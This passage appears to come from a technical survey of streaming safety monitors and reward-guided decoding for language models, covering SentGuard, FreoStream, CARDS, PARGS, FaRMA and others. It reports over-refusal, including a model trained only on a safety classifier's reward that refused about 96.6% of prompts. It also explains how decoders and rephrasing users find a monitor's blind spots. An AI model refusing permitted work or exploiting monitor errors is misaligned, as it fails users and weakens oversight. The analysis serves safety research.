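Two monitors from June 2026 try to reduce false alarms by giving the classifier more information. SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, judges whole sentences instead of tokens. The application holds each new sentence in a buffer, and the monitor checks it while the language model writes the next one. The user sees a sentence only after it passes.

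SentGuard checks the response while the language model is still writing it, so the delay is small. In a simulation with responses of 160 tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds, and SentGuard added 36 milliseconds in total at ordinary writing speeds. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. The simulated responses had 16 chunks of about ten tokens each, so many of these "sentences" are closer to clauses.

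On average across five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On WildGuardTest, one of the five, adding prefixes to a training set of finished responses raised detection within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%. The researchers cut most of the prefixes of harmful responses near the first unsafe sentence.

SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is largest on StreamSafe, where responses include the model's reasoning. SentGuard detected 89.8% of the unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 36.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reached 90.9% by the sixth. However, StreamSafe is SentGuard's own dataset, and the measure counts sentences from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm. If the harm begins in the fourth sentence, a monitor that flags the topic earlier scores as faster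 than one that flags the harm when it appears.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to an existing monitor, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model. That monitor can flag a word like "overdose" even when the text is about prevention. When it flags something, a second version of the same model predicts a summary of the rest of the response, reasons about the whole and makes its own classification. The system stops the response only if both versions classify it as unsafe.

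With GPT-4o as the protected model, wrongful refusals fell from 28.37% to 7.20%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 17.18% to 12.51%. The second opinion caused the drop in wrongful refusals, which went back up to 28.71% without it. Successful attacks stayed about the same without it, at 12.03%, because the protection against them came from additional training of the first monitor. This is expected, since the second opinion can only cancel alarms and can't catch anything the first monitor missed.

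The second opinion also takes time, since it can be up to 1,024 tokens long. It runs alongside the language model, so unless the application holds back the text, the user can keep reading a response that the system is about to stop.

### Stopping a response or steering it

A monitor that only stops responses doesn't affect the text until it raises an alarm, so if the prompts are similar to those used in testing, it should miss about as much harm in use as it did in testing. The test results may no longer apply if a decoder uses the monitor's score to choose between continuations, because the decoder then in effect searches for the monitor's errors. Guided search in mathematics does the same with the errors of a verifier.

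The damage from missed candidates depends on how they score. Suppose 20% of candidate segments are harmful and the monitor misses 5% of those, so 1% of all candidates are harmful but pass. The table shows how often harmful text gets through at one step.

| How safe the missed harmful segments look | Monitor only stops responses | Decoder picks the safest-looking of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe than every harmless segment | 1% | almost never |
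| As safe as a typical harmless segment | 1% | 1.2% |
| Safer than every harmless segment | 1% | 15% |

Steering generation with a safety monitor can make the text safer if the harmful text the monitor misses scores close to the threshold for being flagged. Standard benchmarks don't show how close the misses are, because they only record whether a score crossed the threshold. To find out, developers would need to compare the scores of missed harmful text with those of harmless text.

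People can also apply selection pressure to a stopping monitor by rephrasing a request until an answer gets through. This is a search for the monitor's errors, which is why Anthropic has paid testers to do it. A steering decoder, however, searches on every request, including those from users who want nothing harmful.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that optimising strongly for a safety classifier's approval can make a model refuse nearly every prompt. The developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's verdict as the only reward. Two other judges rated at least 99.7% of its responses safe, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of these refusals were appropriate, because about nine in ten test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers the whole test set, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.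 With a second reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%.

The classifications in that experiment were mostly correct, since refusals are safe, and the problem came from what the reward left out. Reinforcement learning optimizes the score more strongly than choosing among a few candidates does, so guided decoding with the same score would probably have a weaker effect in the same direction.

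The choice of training labels matters more for steering than for stopping. In the earlier example, one opening always ends well and the other ends harmfully 70% of the time, but neither contains anything harmful yet. A monitor trained to find the first unsafe point should score both as safe, which gives the decoder no reason to prefer the better one. A monitor trained on expected harm should score them near 0 and 0.7. Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels can therefore work well for stopping but still allow steering to postpone harm instead of avoiding it. StreamGuard's labels at least target expected harm, which is the right quantity for steering, but they assume that the response continues without steering.

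Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding classifier signals directly into a model's sampling as future work. Developers who do this should keep a separate monitor to stop responses, and its errors should differ from those of the monitor that steers sampling. Two monitors trained on labels from the same classifier are a poor pair for this. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

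## Does waiting for a natural stopping point, or looking ahead, give better judgments?

Developers can get better scores from an unchanged reward model by choosing more carefully what it scores. They can wait until a phrase or sentence is complete, as SentGuard does when it monitors for harm, or they can generate several sample endings for each candidate and score those. Waiting takes little extra computation and removes some noise, but a complete sentence can still lead to a bad ending. Sample endings address the main problem directly, because the reward model then judges finished text, but they can easily take forty times as many tokens as the candidates.

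### Cutting where the base model is uncertain

A cut at an arbitrary token can fall inside a word. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which steers models that describe images, points out that this can lower the score of a candidate that is really better than the others. CARDS (short for cascade reward sampling), the accept-or-reject method of Li and colleagues, instead ends each segment where the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, usually at the start of a new phrase. It measures this uncertainty by entropy:

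H = −(sum over all tokens v of π_base(v | x, prefix) · log π_base(v | x, prefix)).

Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and about 3 when 20 tokens are equally likely. One round of CARDS works as follows.

1. The base model writes tokens until the entropy of the next one reaches a threshold (3.0 for a Llama model and 2.0 for a Mistral model in the experiments), or until the segment reaches a length cap such as 32 tokens.
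2. The reward model scores the prefix together with the new segment.
3. CARDS compares the score with a target that rises with length t: target(t) = r₀ + (t / n) · (r* − r₀). Here n is the maximum length, r* is the reward wanted for the finished response, and r₀ lies halfway between r* and the score of the prompt alone.
4. If the score reaches the target, CARDS keeps the segment. If it falls short by d, CARDS keeps the segment with probability exp(−β · d), and otherwise draws a new one from the same prefix.

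In the experiments, β was about 1.4. With r* = 8.5 and a prompt that scores 2.5, the target starts at 5.5 and reaches 7.0 halfway through the response. A prefix that scores 6.3 there has a 37% chance of acceptance. A complete response with the same score has a 4% chance, because the target is then 8.5.

The rising target makes CARDS stricter about late segments, but CARDS never goes back to an earlier one. If every continuation of an accepted prefix scores 3 points below the target, CARDS rejects about 73 of every 74 segments, and the one it keeps is no better than the rest.

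Li and colleagues measured the cost with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 128 tokens.

| Method | Tokens generated per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

CARDS took about a third as long as best-of-20, and about a fifth as long with Mistral-7B. It still generated at least six tokens for every one it kept.

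The safety gains were smaller. GPT-4o judged how often each method's responses complied with harmful requests from AdvBench (520 prompts) and SafeRLHF (200 prompts).

| Test and base model | No guidance | Best-of-N | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama | 100% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| AdvBench, Mistral | 71% | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| SafeRLHF, Llama | 96% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| SafeRLHF, Mistral | 85% | 88% | 90% | 82% |

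CARDS had the lowest figure in every row, but it beat best-of-N by only 2 to 6 points, and with this many prompts any one of those differences could be due to chance. The Llama model still complied with more than 90% of requests.

CARDS also raised the guiding reward model's score much more than other measures of quality. With Mistral, that score rose from 5.05 to 12.49, while a different reward model's score rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. GPT-4's rating of Mistral's answers rose from 7.05 to 7.65 out of 10. The answers did improve, but much of the extra reward is probably specific to the guiding reward model.

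Choosing cuts by entropy rather than punctuation saves computation but doesn't seem to improve the judgments. When Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead, GPT-4's rating rose slightly, from 7.66 to 7.80, and the number of generated tokens rose from 568 to 880. Where the cut falls still appears to matter. When CARDS wrote four responses in parallel and cut them all at the same points, based on their average entropy, the reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and GPT-4's rating fell from 7.66 to 7.48.

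### A complete sentence is not always a quiet position

A chess position is quiet when its static evaluation is unlikely to change sharply in the next few moves. CARDS cuts the text just before a token that the base model is unsure about, where the response could often still go in many directions. These invented openings of a reply to the user who wants to fall asleep faster show that completeness and stability are different properties.

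| Prefix | Complete? | Quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| A regular bedtime helps most people. | yes | yes, nearly all continuations add more harmless advice |
| Sleeping pills work in different ways. | yes | no, the next sentence may warn about doses or suggest a double one |
| I can't recommend a dose without | no | yes, nearly all continuations refer the user to a doctor |
| Try taking | no | no |

Entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, because it measures uncertainty about the next word, not the outcome. Twenty equally likely words give an entropy of 3 whether they all lead to good advice or half of them lead to dangerous advice. But a choice between only two words, such as "but" and "so", has an entropy of at most 0.69 even if the whole outcome depends on it. CARDS wouldn't end the segment there, so the base model would keep writing and the reward model would at least score a segment that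 includes the choice.

Waiting for a complete phrase can make the scores steadier, but it gives the reward model no information about what comes next. It also helps the search because, when CARDS rejects a segment, the replacement starts where the base model has many options and is likely to write something different.

### Spending more on the first blocks

AdaSearch, the front-loaded blockwise search of Quamar and colleagues, uses blocks of a fixed length, 32 tokens or 64 for mathematics, rather than natural stopping points. A best-of-30 search generates 30 responses of 128 tokens, or 3,840 tokens in total. AdaSearch generates the same number over four 32-token blocks, for example with 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, or more evenly with 42, 34, 26 and 18.

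GPT-4.1 compared each guided response with an unguided one from the same base model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the guided response won, averaged over eight base models. The shrinking and growing columns each average three schedules.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Growing | Even | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
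| IMDb, positive film reviews | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

The shrinking schedules beat best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. Most of the gain comes from choosing block by block, since an even split already wins by about 4 to 8 points, and shrinking the later blocks adds less than 2. These results favour stepwise choice more than Lin and Zhang's comparison, in which best-of-64 beat ARGS. Scoring blocks of 32 tokens instead of single tokens may explain part of the difference.

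The exception is Pythia-6.9B on GSM8K, where the shrinking schedules won 19.1% of comparisons and best-of-30 won 21.7%. GPT-4.1 therefore preferred Pythia's unguided solutions about four times in five. Both methods also lost to unguided text with Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Quamar and colleagues suspect that the reward model scores multi-step reasoning poorly, and mention that some base models don't mark their steps the way this reward model needs. The win rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to prefer longer and more detailed solutions.

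The budgets match only in generated tokens. The reward model processes prefixes again at each stage, so it processes 6,656 response tokens when the number of candidates goes from 64 to 32, 16 and 8, compared with 3,840 for best-of-30. This hardly matters for the harmlessness tests, because their reward model is tiny.

A shrinking schedule leaves only 8 candidates for the last block, compared with 30 under an even split. Whether 8 are enough to avoid a harmful last block depends on why the harm occurs. The table shows how often a decoder would keep a harmful one under three assumptions.

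| Candidates for the last block | With 8 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Half are harmful, and the reward model detects them all | 0.4% | almost never |
| 90% are harmful, and the reward model detects them all | 43% | 4% |
| 1 in 200 is harmful and outscores every harmless one | 4% | 14% |

Keeping few candidates late in the response is dangerous mainly when the response is already heading towards harm, as it is after a long postponement. Otherwise it can be safer, because the search is less likely to pick a candidate that was scored too high by mistake. The reported win rates can't settle the question, since the harmlessness tests stopped at 128 tokens. But Quamar and colleagues found that cutting the number of candidates to a tenth or a fifth at each block worked less well than cutting it roughly in half.

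### Scoring sampled endings

A decoder can look ahead by sampling several complete endings for each candidate, scoring the finished responses with the reward model, and averaging the scores. The average estimates the extended prefix's expected reward when the base model completes it. The reward model then scores finished responses, the kind of text it was trained on, and its scores no longer depend on predicting how a partial response will continue.

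The difficulty with looking ahead is the number of tokens it requires. At the first step, four candidate segments of 20 tokens take 80 tokens, and four rollouts of 200 tokens for each candidate take another 3,200. Over a response of 220 tokens, the rollouts get shorter as less text remains, but the total still comes to about 18,500 tokens. That is enough to generate 84 whole responses, so the fair comparison for this kind of lookahead is best-of-84.

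Four rollouts also give only a rough estimate of harm. If one candidate leads to harm 10% of the time and another 40% of the time, a decoder that compares them by counting harmful endings in four rollouts each will pick the worse one about 17% of the time.

Much more searching doesn't necessarily help. *MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for agents that solve problems with search and code tools. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, a tree search that simulated every candidate to the end used about 100 times as many tokens as the paper's own short lookahead, but solved only 48.8% of the problems on average, compared with 63.5% for the lookahead. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 52.9%.

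### How far ahead to look

One way to save tokens is to use shorter rollouts. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) studies the effect of search depth in machine translation, without a reward model. Its Lookahead Beam Search scores each prefix by its log-probability plus the highest log-probability achievable over the next d tokens. At d = 0 this is ordinary beam search, and with unlimited depth it finds the most probable translation.

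A lookahead depth of 2 gave the best overall translations from English to French, ahead of 0, 1 and 3. With five beams, the time per sentence rose from 2 seconds at depth 0 to 23, 54 and 103 seconds at depths 1, 2 and 3. The test used only 100 sentences, so the exact best depth is uncertain. But exhaustive search is known to do badly in translation, where the most probable output is often an empty string. Deeper search found more probable translations, which were not always better. A reward model's systematic errors could likewise cause deeper search to produce worse text.

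Newer methods look a little further ahead, but many rely on the base model's own confidence. *AdaDec* (2025), a method for writing code, extends each candidate token with a short greedy continuation and keeps the candidate whose whole continuation scores best. MAXS uses four rollouts of four steps and favours candidates whose log-probabilities improve and stay steady. Lookahead substantially raised its average reasoning accuracy, from 58.5% to 63.5% with one base model and from 33.4% to 42.9% with another, using 4.0 and 2.3 times as many tokens. But confidence is a poor guide to safety, because a model can describe a dangerous procedure fluently and with high confidence.

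A reward model could score the short rollouts instead, but it would again be scoring unfinished text. A three-segment rollout can reveal a hazard that begins within those segments, but if the hazardous part of a response usually begins five segments later, the rollout will usually miss it. By the time a rollout reaches the hazard, the decoder has already committed to the opening.

### Evidence from robots and household agents

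Looking ahead should be especially valuable in physical environments, where actions are hard to undo, but the evidence is mixed. The main decoder of Nguyen and colleagues uses no rollouts, but they also tested a version that looks ahead at most once, early in an attempt. It compares the current action with up to two alternatives, simulates four continuations of each, and chooses the action most likely to lead to completion without a safety violation. On one set of 172 simulated fetching tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, while the share that succeeded at all stayed at 58.7%. The increase amounts to four attempts and could easily be chance. The rollouts also require a simulator that can run several continuations from the same state, and they are only as reliable as that simulator.

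Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *SafeBranch*, where they trained household agents to avoid hazards such as a stove left on. When they added lookahead to the untrained agent as a baseline, its task success fell from 65.6% to 21.9%, and its safe success fell from 3.1% to zero. On two variants with unfamiliar objects or tasks, task success fell even more sharply, and safe success stayed between 4 and 7%. This is only one implementation, and it served as a baseline for a competing method, but it shows that lookahead can greatly reduce an agent's task success without making it safer.

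### Looking ahead only where it matters

Since rollouts take a lot of compute, several methods from 2026 use them selectively. *DeepLook* (2026) uses them only when the base model's confidence drops. It discards the segment where the drop occurred, generates several replacements, and extends each by a few segments used only for scoring. It keeps the replacement whose continuation has the highest confidence.

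Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, carry many partial responses forward at once. After each block, their method can copy responses with high rewards and drop those with low ones, which leaves duplicates. It looks ahead only for duplicates whose reward is still low:

1. The base model redraws the last few blocks of the duplicate.
2. Short rollouts estimate the prospects of both the old version and the new one.
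3. The method accepts the new version with a probability that rises with its estimated advantage.

Unlike CARDS, this method can revise text that the decoder has already accepted. The paper also proves that weights based on prefixes alone can be far from the ideal ones, and that the extra error from estimating the future with rollouts shrinks as more rollouts are used. Rollouts take a lot of compute even when used selectively, so *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) trains a small predictor to replace them.

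MAXS stops its rollouts early once the candidates' values are nearly equal, since the choice between them then hardly matters. In the experiments, stopping early saved only about 1% of the tokens.

### A quiescence rule for text

Quiescence search in chess looks further ahead from unstable positions and accepts the static score of quiet ones. None of the methods above does quite the same for text. The chess comparison suggests treating a candidate as quiet if its sampled endings get similar rewards, though this rule is not a published method.

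1. Write two complete endings for each candidate and score the finished responses.
2. If the two scores are within a tolerance of each other, treat the candidate as quiet and use their average as its value.
3. If they differ by more, write four more endings for that candidate and average all six.
4. Before committing, write two more endings for the candidate in the lead. If another candidate now has a higher value, repeat this step for the new leader.

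Step 4 protects against two endings that agree by luck, much as Greenblatt's chess program looked further along each new best line.

We can apply the rule to the user whose mostly harmless question includes a request for hazardous details. Each ending is 200 tokens long and the tolerance is 0.5.

| Candidate | Score now | First two endings | Further endings | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the hazardous part, offers other help | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 (as leader) | 0.80 |
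| Starts with general background | 0.7 | 0.9, −1.0 | −1.0, −1.0, 0.9, −1.0 | −0.37 |
| Asks what the user needs | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7 | none | 0.65 |
| Refuses everything | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 | none | 0.30 |

The raw scores favour the background candidate, but the rule chooses the one that declines only the hazardous part. The rule uses 14 endings here, or 2,800 tokens. The background candidate ends well 30% of the time, so its first two endings will both look good in 9% of cases. Step 4 reduces the chance of choosing it to about 0.8%. Writing four endings for every candidate would give the same 0.8% but use 3,200 tokens, whereas the rule uses about 2,400 on average. This saving of about a quarter is useful, but much smaller than what chess programs gain by searching only captures. A chess program can list the captures in a position with almost no computation, while a text decoder has to write endings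 to find out whether a prefix is quiet.

The sampled endings are finished responses, so the decoder can also store the best one and return it if the response it goes on to build scores lower. In this example, that would be the background response that scored 0.9, and plain best-of-N would probably have found something equally good. The rule helps more when a response contains several forks. If each of five forks goes well only 30% of the time, about one whole response in 400 gets all five right. A stepwise method can handle the forks one at a time if each has its own effect on the reward.

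*When is more search useful?* (2026), a study of translation, gives some support to using disagreement as a signal. It examines which sentences benefit from additional candidates. For a method that picks the candidate most similar to the others, diversity of meaning among the candidates was the most consistent predictor of further gains. It was harder to predict how many candidates a sentence would need. This suggests that disagreement can show where to search further but not when to stop, so the fixed numbers in steps 3 and 4 are partly guesswork.

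### When sampled endings agree but the prefix is not safe

The rule fails when harmful endings are too rare to turn up in the sample. If 2% of a candidate's endings are harmful, a sample of two will include a harmful one only 4% of the time, and the four endings sampled for a leading candidate will include one 8% of the time. The decoder would need 149 endings for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 3,000 if one ending in 1,000 is harmful. Such a candidate looks safe, but even at the lower rate, a million responses would include about 1,000 harmful ones.

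Agreement among the scores is also misleading when the reward model overrates every ending in the same way. The scores then have a small spread and a high average, so the rule accepts the candidate after four endings.

Finally, the base model generates the rollouts without guidance, so they understate how often later guided steps will pick a rare harmful segment that the reward model overrates. Generating them with the guided decoder would correct this, but each rollout would require its own search.

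## Can a reward model be trained to judge unfinished text?

Training a reward model on prefixes often makes it a better guide, and a single training run replaces the computation needed to look ahead in every answer. Labeling the prefixes is the hard part, because people judge finished responses. Each method has to derive labels for unfinished responses from finished ones, and each way of doing this introduces different errors. Whether the trained model then beats best-of-N depends on the task and on how much computation each method gets.

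A hypothetical example shows how the labels differ. A user asks how to fall asleep faster, and the base model generates two harmless openings.

| Opening | Possible ending | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping pills work in different ways. | warns about side effects and suggests seeing a doctor | 2 |
| Sleeping pills work in different ways. | suggests a double dose | −4 |
| A regular bedtime helps most people. | adds more sound advice | 1 |

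After the pills opening, the base model reaches each of the two endings half the time.

### Copying the verdict to every prefix

The simplest recipe is PARGS, the 2024 method in which Rashid and colleagues copy the labels of finished responses to their prefixes. For every length i, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r(x, first i tokens of y_l)).

Training on prefix pairs needs no new annotations and no samples from the base model. Using prefixes of every length would make the training set enormous, so Rashid and colleagues drew a random subset of prefix pairs and trained an existing reward model on them for one more epoch. On a summarisation task, guidance reached an average reward of 1.64 with equal numbers of prefix pairs and full pairs, 2.36 with twice as many prefix pairs, and 2.23 with three times as many. Training took about an hour on four GPUs for each multiple.

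They compared the methods on 100 prompts per task, and a separate reward model graded the finished responses. Standard errors were mostly around 0.2.

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
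| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The greedy version of PARGS is the fairest comparison with ARGS, because ARGS also takes the top-scoring token. In that comparison, training on prefixes clearly improved summaries but made no difference on dialogue. Even with sampling, PARGS was not significantly better than ARGS on dialogue (p = 0.46).

Best-of-10 received much higher rewards than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback. Those rewards may be inflated if the same model selected and graded the responses, but GPT-4 also preferred best-of-10, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. On summaries, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to best-of-10 in 55% of comparisons.

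PARGS' success on summaries was with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. When Rashid and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2025 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they measured 1.56 for PARGS and 1.46 for ARGS, a difference well within the margin of error.

Reward-guided decoding was also tested on English-to-German translation, with machine translations and human corrections as the training pairs. Plain greedy decoding had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, of 31.7. ARGS, which uses an ordinary reward model, scored 29.4, and greedy PARGS, which uses one trained on prefixes, scored 33.2. ARGS may therefore have made the translations worse, and prefix training may have fixed this, but the reported errors all exceed 3 points. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, identifies these errors as standard deviations, which measure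 the spread of the scores rather than the precision of the averages.

Prefix training didn't remove the need to limit β either. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidate tokens, the average reward rose to 3.88 at β = 1.5 and stayed there at β = 2, then fell to 2.65 at β = 2.5. ARGS had shown a similar rise and fall.

PARGS does not clearly take less computation than best-of-N. Rashid and colleagues estimate that its reward-model calls add 0.47 times the base model's computation for Llama-2-7B and 4.3 times for GPT-2 Large, while best-of-10 always adds 9 times. But they count each call as processing one token. Their reward model, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions, so it must reprocess the whole prefix for every candidate. In the 2025 comparison, where the reward model was as large as the base model, PARGS took 31 minutes to write 100 summaries and the unguided model took 2. Writing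 ten unguided summaries per prompt one after another would have taken about 20 minutes.

### What copied labels miss

Suppose the preference data contain 100 pairs in which one response begins with the pills opening and the other with the bedtime opening. The people or models who wrote the responses usually continued the pills opening sensibly, so it won 80 times. PARGS learns to score the pills opening log(80/20), or about 1.4 points, higher. At β = 1, guidance multiplies its odds against the bedtime opening by four. But the base model follows the pills opening with advice to take a double dose half the time. The score doesn't reflect this because the labels depend on how the responses in the dataset ended rather than how this model would end them.

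The lead would also be 1.4 points if the 20 losing responses were merely dull, since a copied label records only which response won. If both responses in a pair share the pills opening, their prefixes are identical there, so the model learns nothing about the opening from that pair, even if one response is excellent and the other dangerous.

Rashid used summaries to test the assumption behind copied labels. The base model completed each rejected summary three times, starting from its first quarter or its first half. The preferred summary scored higher than all three completions 62% of the time when they started from the first quarter, and 60% when they started from the first half. If the four were equally good on average, this would happen 25% of the time, and Rashid concludes that the assumption is reasonable.

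However, the preferred summary may have won because its writer was better than the base model, not because the rejected prefix was bad. If the prefix were the cause, keeping more of it should have made the completions worse and the preferred summary win more often, but the preferred summary won slightly less often. Completing the preferred prefixes with the same base model would separate the two explanations.

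### Learning from the base model's own continuations

Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, avoids the mismatch with the dataset by training on text from the model it will steer. The simpler of its two versions works as follows.

1. The base model writes responses to the training prompts.
2. An ordinary reward model scores each finished response.
3. A value model learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the response.

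The loss for one response is

loss = ½ · (sum over t of (V(x, first t tokens) − r(x, y))²).

A single response provides a target for all its prefixes. Each target is noisy, because the same prefix could have ended differently, but the squared error is lowest when the model predicts the mean target for each prefix. Half of the responses with the pills opening have a target of 2 and half have −4, so the model learns to predict −1. Mudgal and colleagues prove, under regularity assumptions, that training on these noisy targets converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true means as targets.

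Their other version, CD-Q, compares each prefix with its possible next tokens. The target for a prefix s is

sum over v of π_base(v | s) · V(s + v),

and at the end of the response it is the actual reward. Training can then use responses from any source, because the base model's probabilities enter through the formula. The price is that training needs the base model's probabilities and the value model's predictions for the whole vocabulary at every position.

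In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) also train a value model on responses from the unchanged base model. They use TD(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method whose targets mix the final reward with the value model's own predictions for later prefixes. With λ = 1, the targets use only the final reward. Lower values rely more on the predictions, which reduces noise but can pass on their errors.

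During generation, the value model scores only the k most probable tokens, and the method gives all others the average of those k scores. Rare tokens therefore remain possible, whereas ARGS excludes them. If the base model uses m units of computation per token and the value model uses n, guided decoding uses about m + kn per token, compared with N(m + n) for best-of-N. With k = 20 and a value model a tenth the size of the base model, guided decoding takes about three times as much computation as unguided decoding.

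On summaries, the method did about as well as best-of-128. GPT-4 preferred it in 49.1% of direct comparisons, averaged over accuracy to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. Results on HH-RLHF dialogue were also comparable. Han and colleagues report that the method reduces computation by a factor of six or more, which makes this the strongest case here for learning a value instead of sampling whole responses.

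The same kind of target looks much weaker in the PARGS experiments, where Controlled Decoding scored 0.32 on summaries and −1.08 on dialogue, lower than ARGS on both. The target itself may not be the cause, because base models, reward models and tuning all differ between the papers, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

Mudgal and colleagues obtained better results when the value model chose among blocks of text. Their blockwise search matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, and it can show text after each block instead of waiting for whole responses. Fewer candidates don't necessarily mean weaker steering, though. For best-of-K over a response of B blocks, their upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model is

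B · (log K − (K − 1)/K).

This comes to 5.1 for best-of-4 over eight blocks and 3.2 for best-of-64 over whole responses, where B = 1. Choosing among a few candidates at each block can therefore move the text further from the base model than choosing once among many whole responses, and the value model was trained only on text from the base model.

### When steering changes the continuations

Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling learn values that are accurate only if the base model finishes the response alone, which it no longer does once those values steer decoding. For the pills opening, suppose the decoder draws four candidates at the point that determines whether the response turns out well or badly.

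| Who writes the rest | Share that ends well | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 50% | −1.0 |
| Decoder with a scorer that recognises the bad ending | 94% | 1.6 |
| Decoder with a scorer that overrates the bad ending | 6% | −3.6 |

The value model learns a value of −1 for the pills opening in every case, so it ranks that opening below the bedtime opening, which always leads to 1. With a good scorer, −1 is too low, and the decoder loses 0.6 points by choosing the bedtime opening. With a bad scorer, the ranking is right, but −1 is far too high. If the bedtime opening led to −2 instead, the decoder would choose the pills opening and do considerably worse.

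Steering also leads to prefixes that are rare in the value model's training data. Suppose one segment in ten from the base model has an enthusiastic tone and the value model always scores such segments highest. A decoder that picks each segment from 16 candidates will find at least one enthusiastic candidate 81% of the time. After five segments, 36% of the steered responses will be enthusiastic throughout, compared with one in 100,000 from the base model. A training set of 100,000 base-model responses would therefore contain about one such prefix. The value model has to extrapolate to score these prefixes, and if it overrates enthusiasm, nothing in its training data corrects the error.

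Han and colleagues explicitly assume that the base model needs only a small change, and their approach depends on this. If so, the base model's continuations remain a fair guide. Mudgal and colleagues likewise restrict their evaluation to a KL divergence below 10, because models show clear signs of overfitting beyond that. But 10 is a generous limit, since at that divergence a guided response is on (geometric) average about 22,000 times less probable under the base model than under the guided one.

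The obvious correction is to generate responses with the steered decoder, train the value model on them, and repeat. But each round changes the decoder, so the values are always slightly out of date. Han and colleagues blame this kind of circular dependence for the instability of standard reinforcement learning, and train on a fixed base model to avoid it. One extra round might still be worthwhile if the value model's predictions are very inaccurate on a fresh set of steered responses.

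### Scoring a prefix by its best next token

FaRMA, short for "Faster Reward Model for Alignment", doesn't use the base model's continuations at all. Rashid and colleagues proposed it in 2025 on the principle that a prefix should score as high as the best response it could become. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs and a second loss,

½ · (V(s) − maximum over v of V(s + v))²,

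which pulls the score of a prefix towards that of its best next token. The prefixes for this loss come from preferred responses in the same dataset.

Computing the maximum with an ordinary reward model would be far too slow, because it takes one call for each token in the vocabulary. FaRMA's reward model has the output layer of a language model, so a single call on the prefix scores every possible next token. This makes the training practical and speeds up decoding, because guidance needs one reward-model call per token instead of ten. The average time to generate a summary fell from 19.4 seconds with earlier token-level guidance to 2.99 seconds.

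| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes for 100 summaries | Reward, dialogue | Minutes for 50 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |

FaRMA is clearly faster. Its gain in quality is fairly clear on summaries, but on dialogue its lead over PARGS is about one standard error. A version with a reward model half as large took three minutes on dialogue and scored 1.41, the same as ARGS.

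Rashid and colleagues left out best-of-N because CARDS had earlier achieved higher reward with less computation. But they ran CARDS with a low reward target. When they raised the target to 4.25, CARDS reached 2.16 on summaries and 2.81 on dialogue, though it took 45 and 50 minutes. The comparison therefore shows that FaRMA is a good choice when time is short, but does not establish whether FaRMA would beat a small best-of-N run given the same five minutes.

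Training FaRMA for summaries took more compute than DPO, which fine-tunes the language model directly on preference pairs. FaRMA took 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or about 4.7 GPU-hours, while DPO took 2.5 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU and reached a similar reward of 2.08. The DPO run updated only a small set of added weights, which reduces the compute it needs. FaRMA is more flexible, since developers can adjust β or remove the guidance without retraining.

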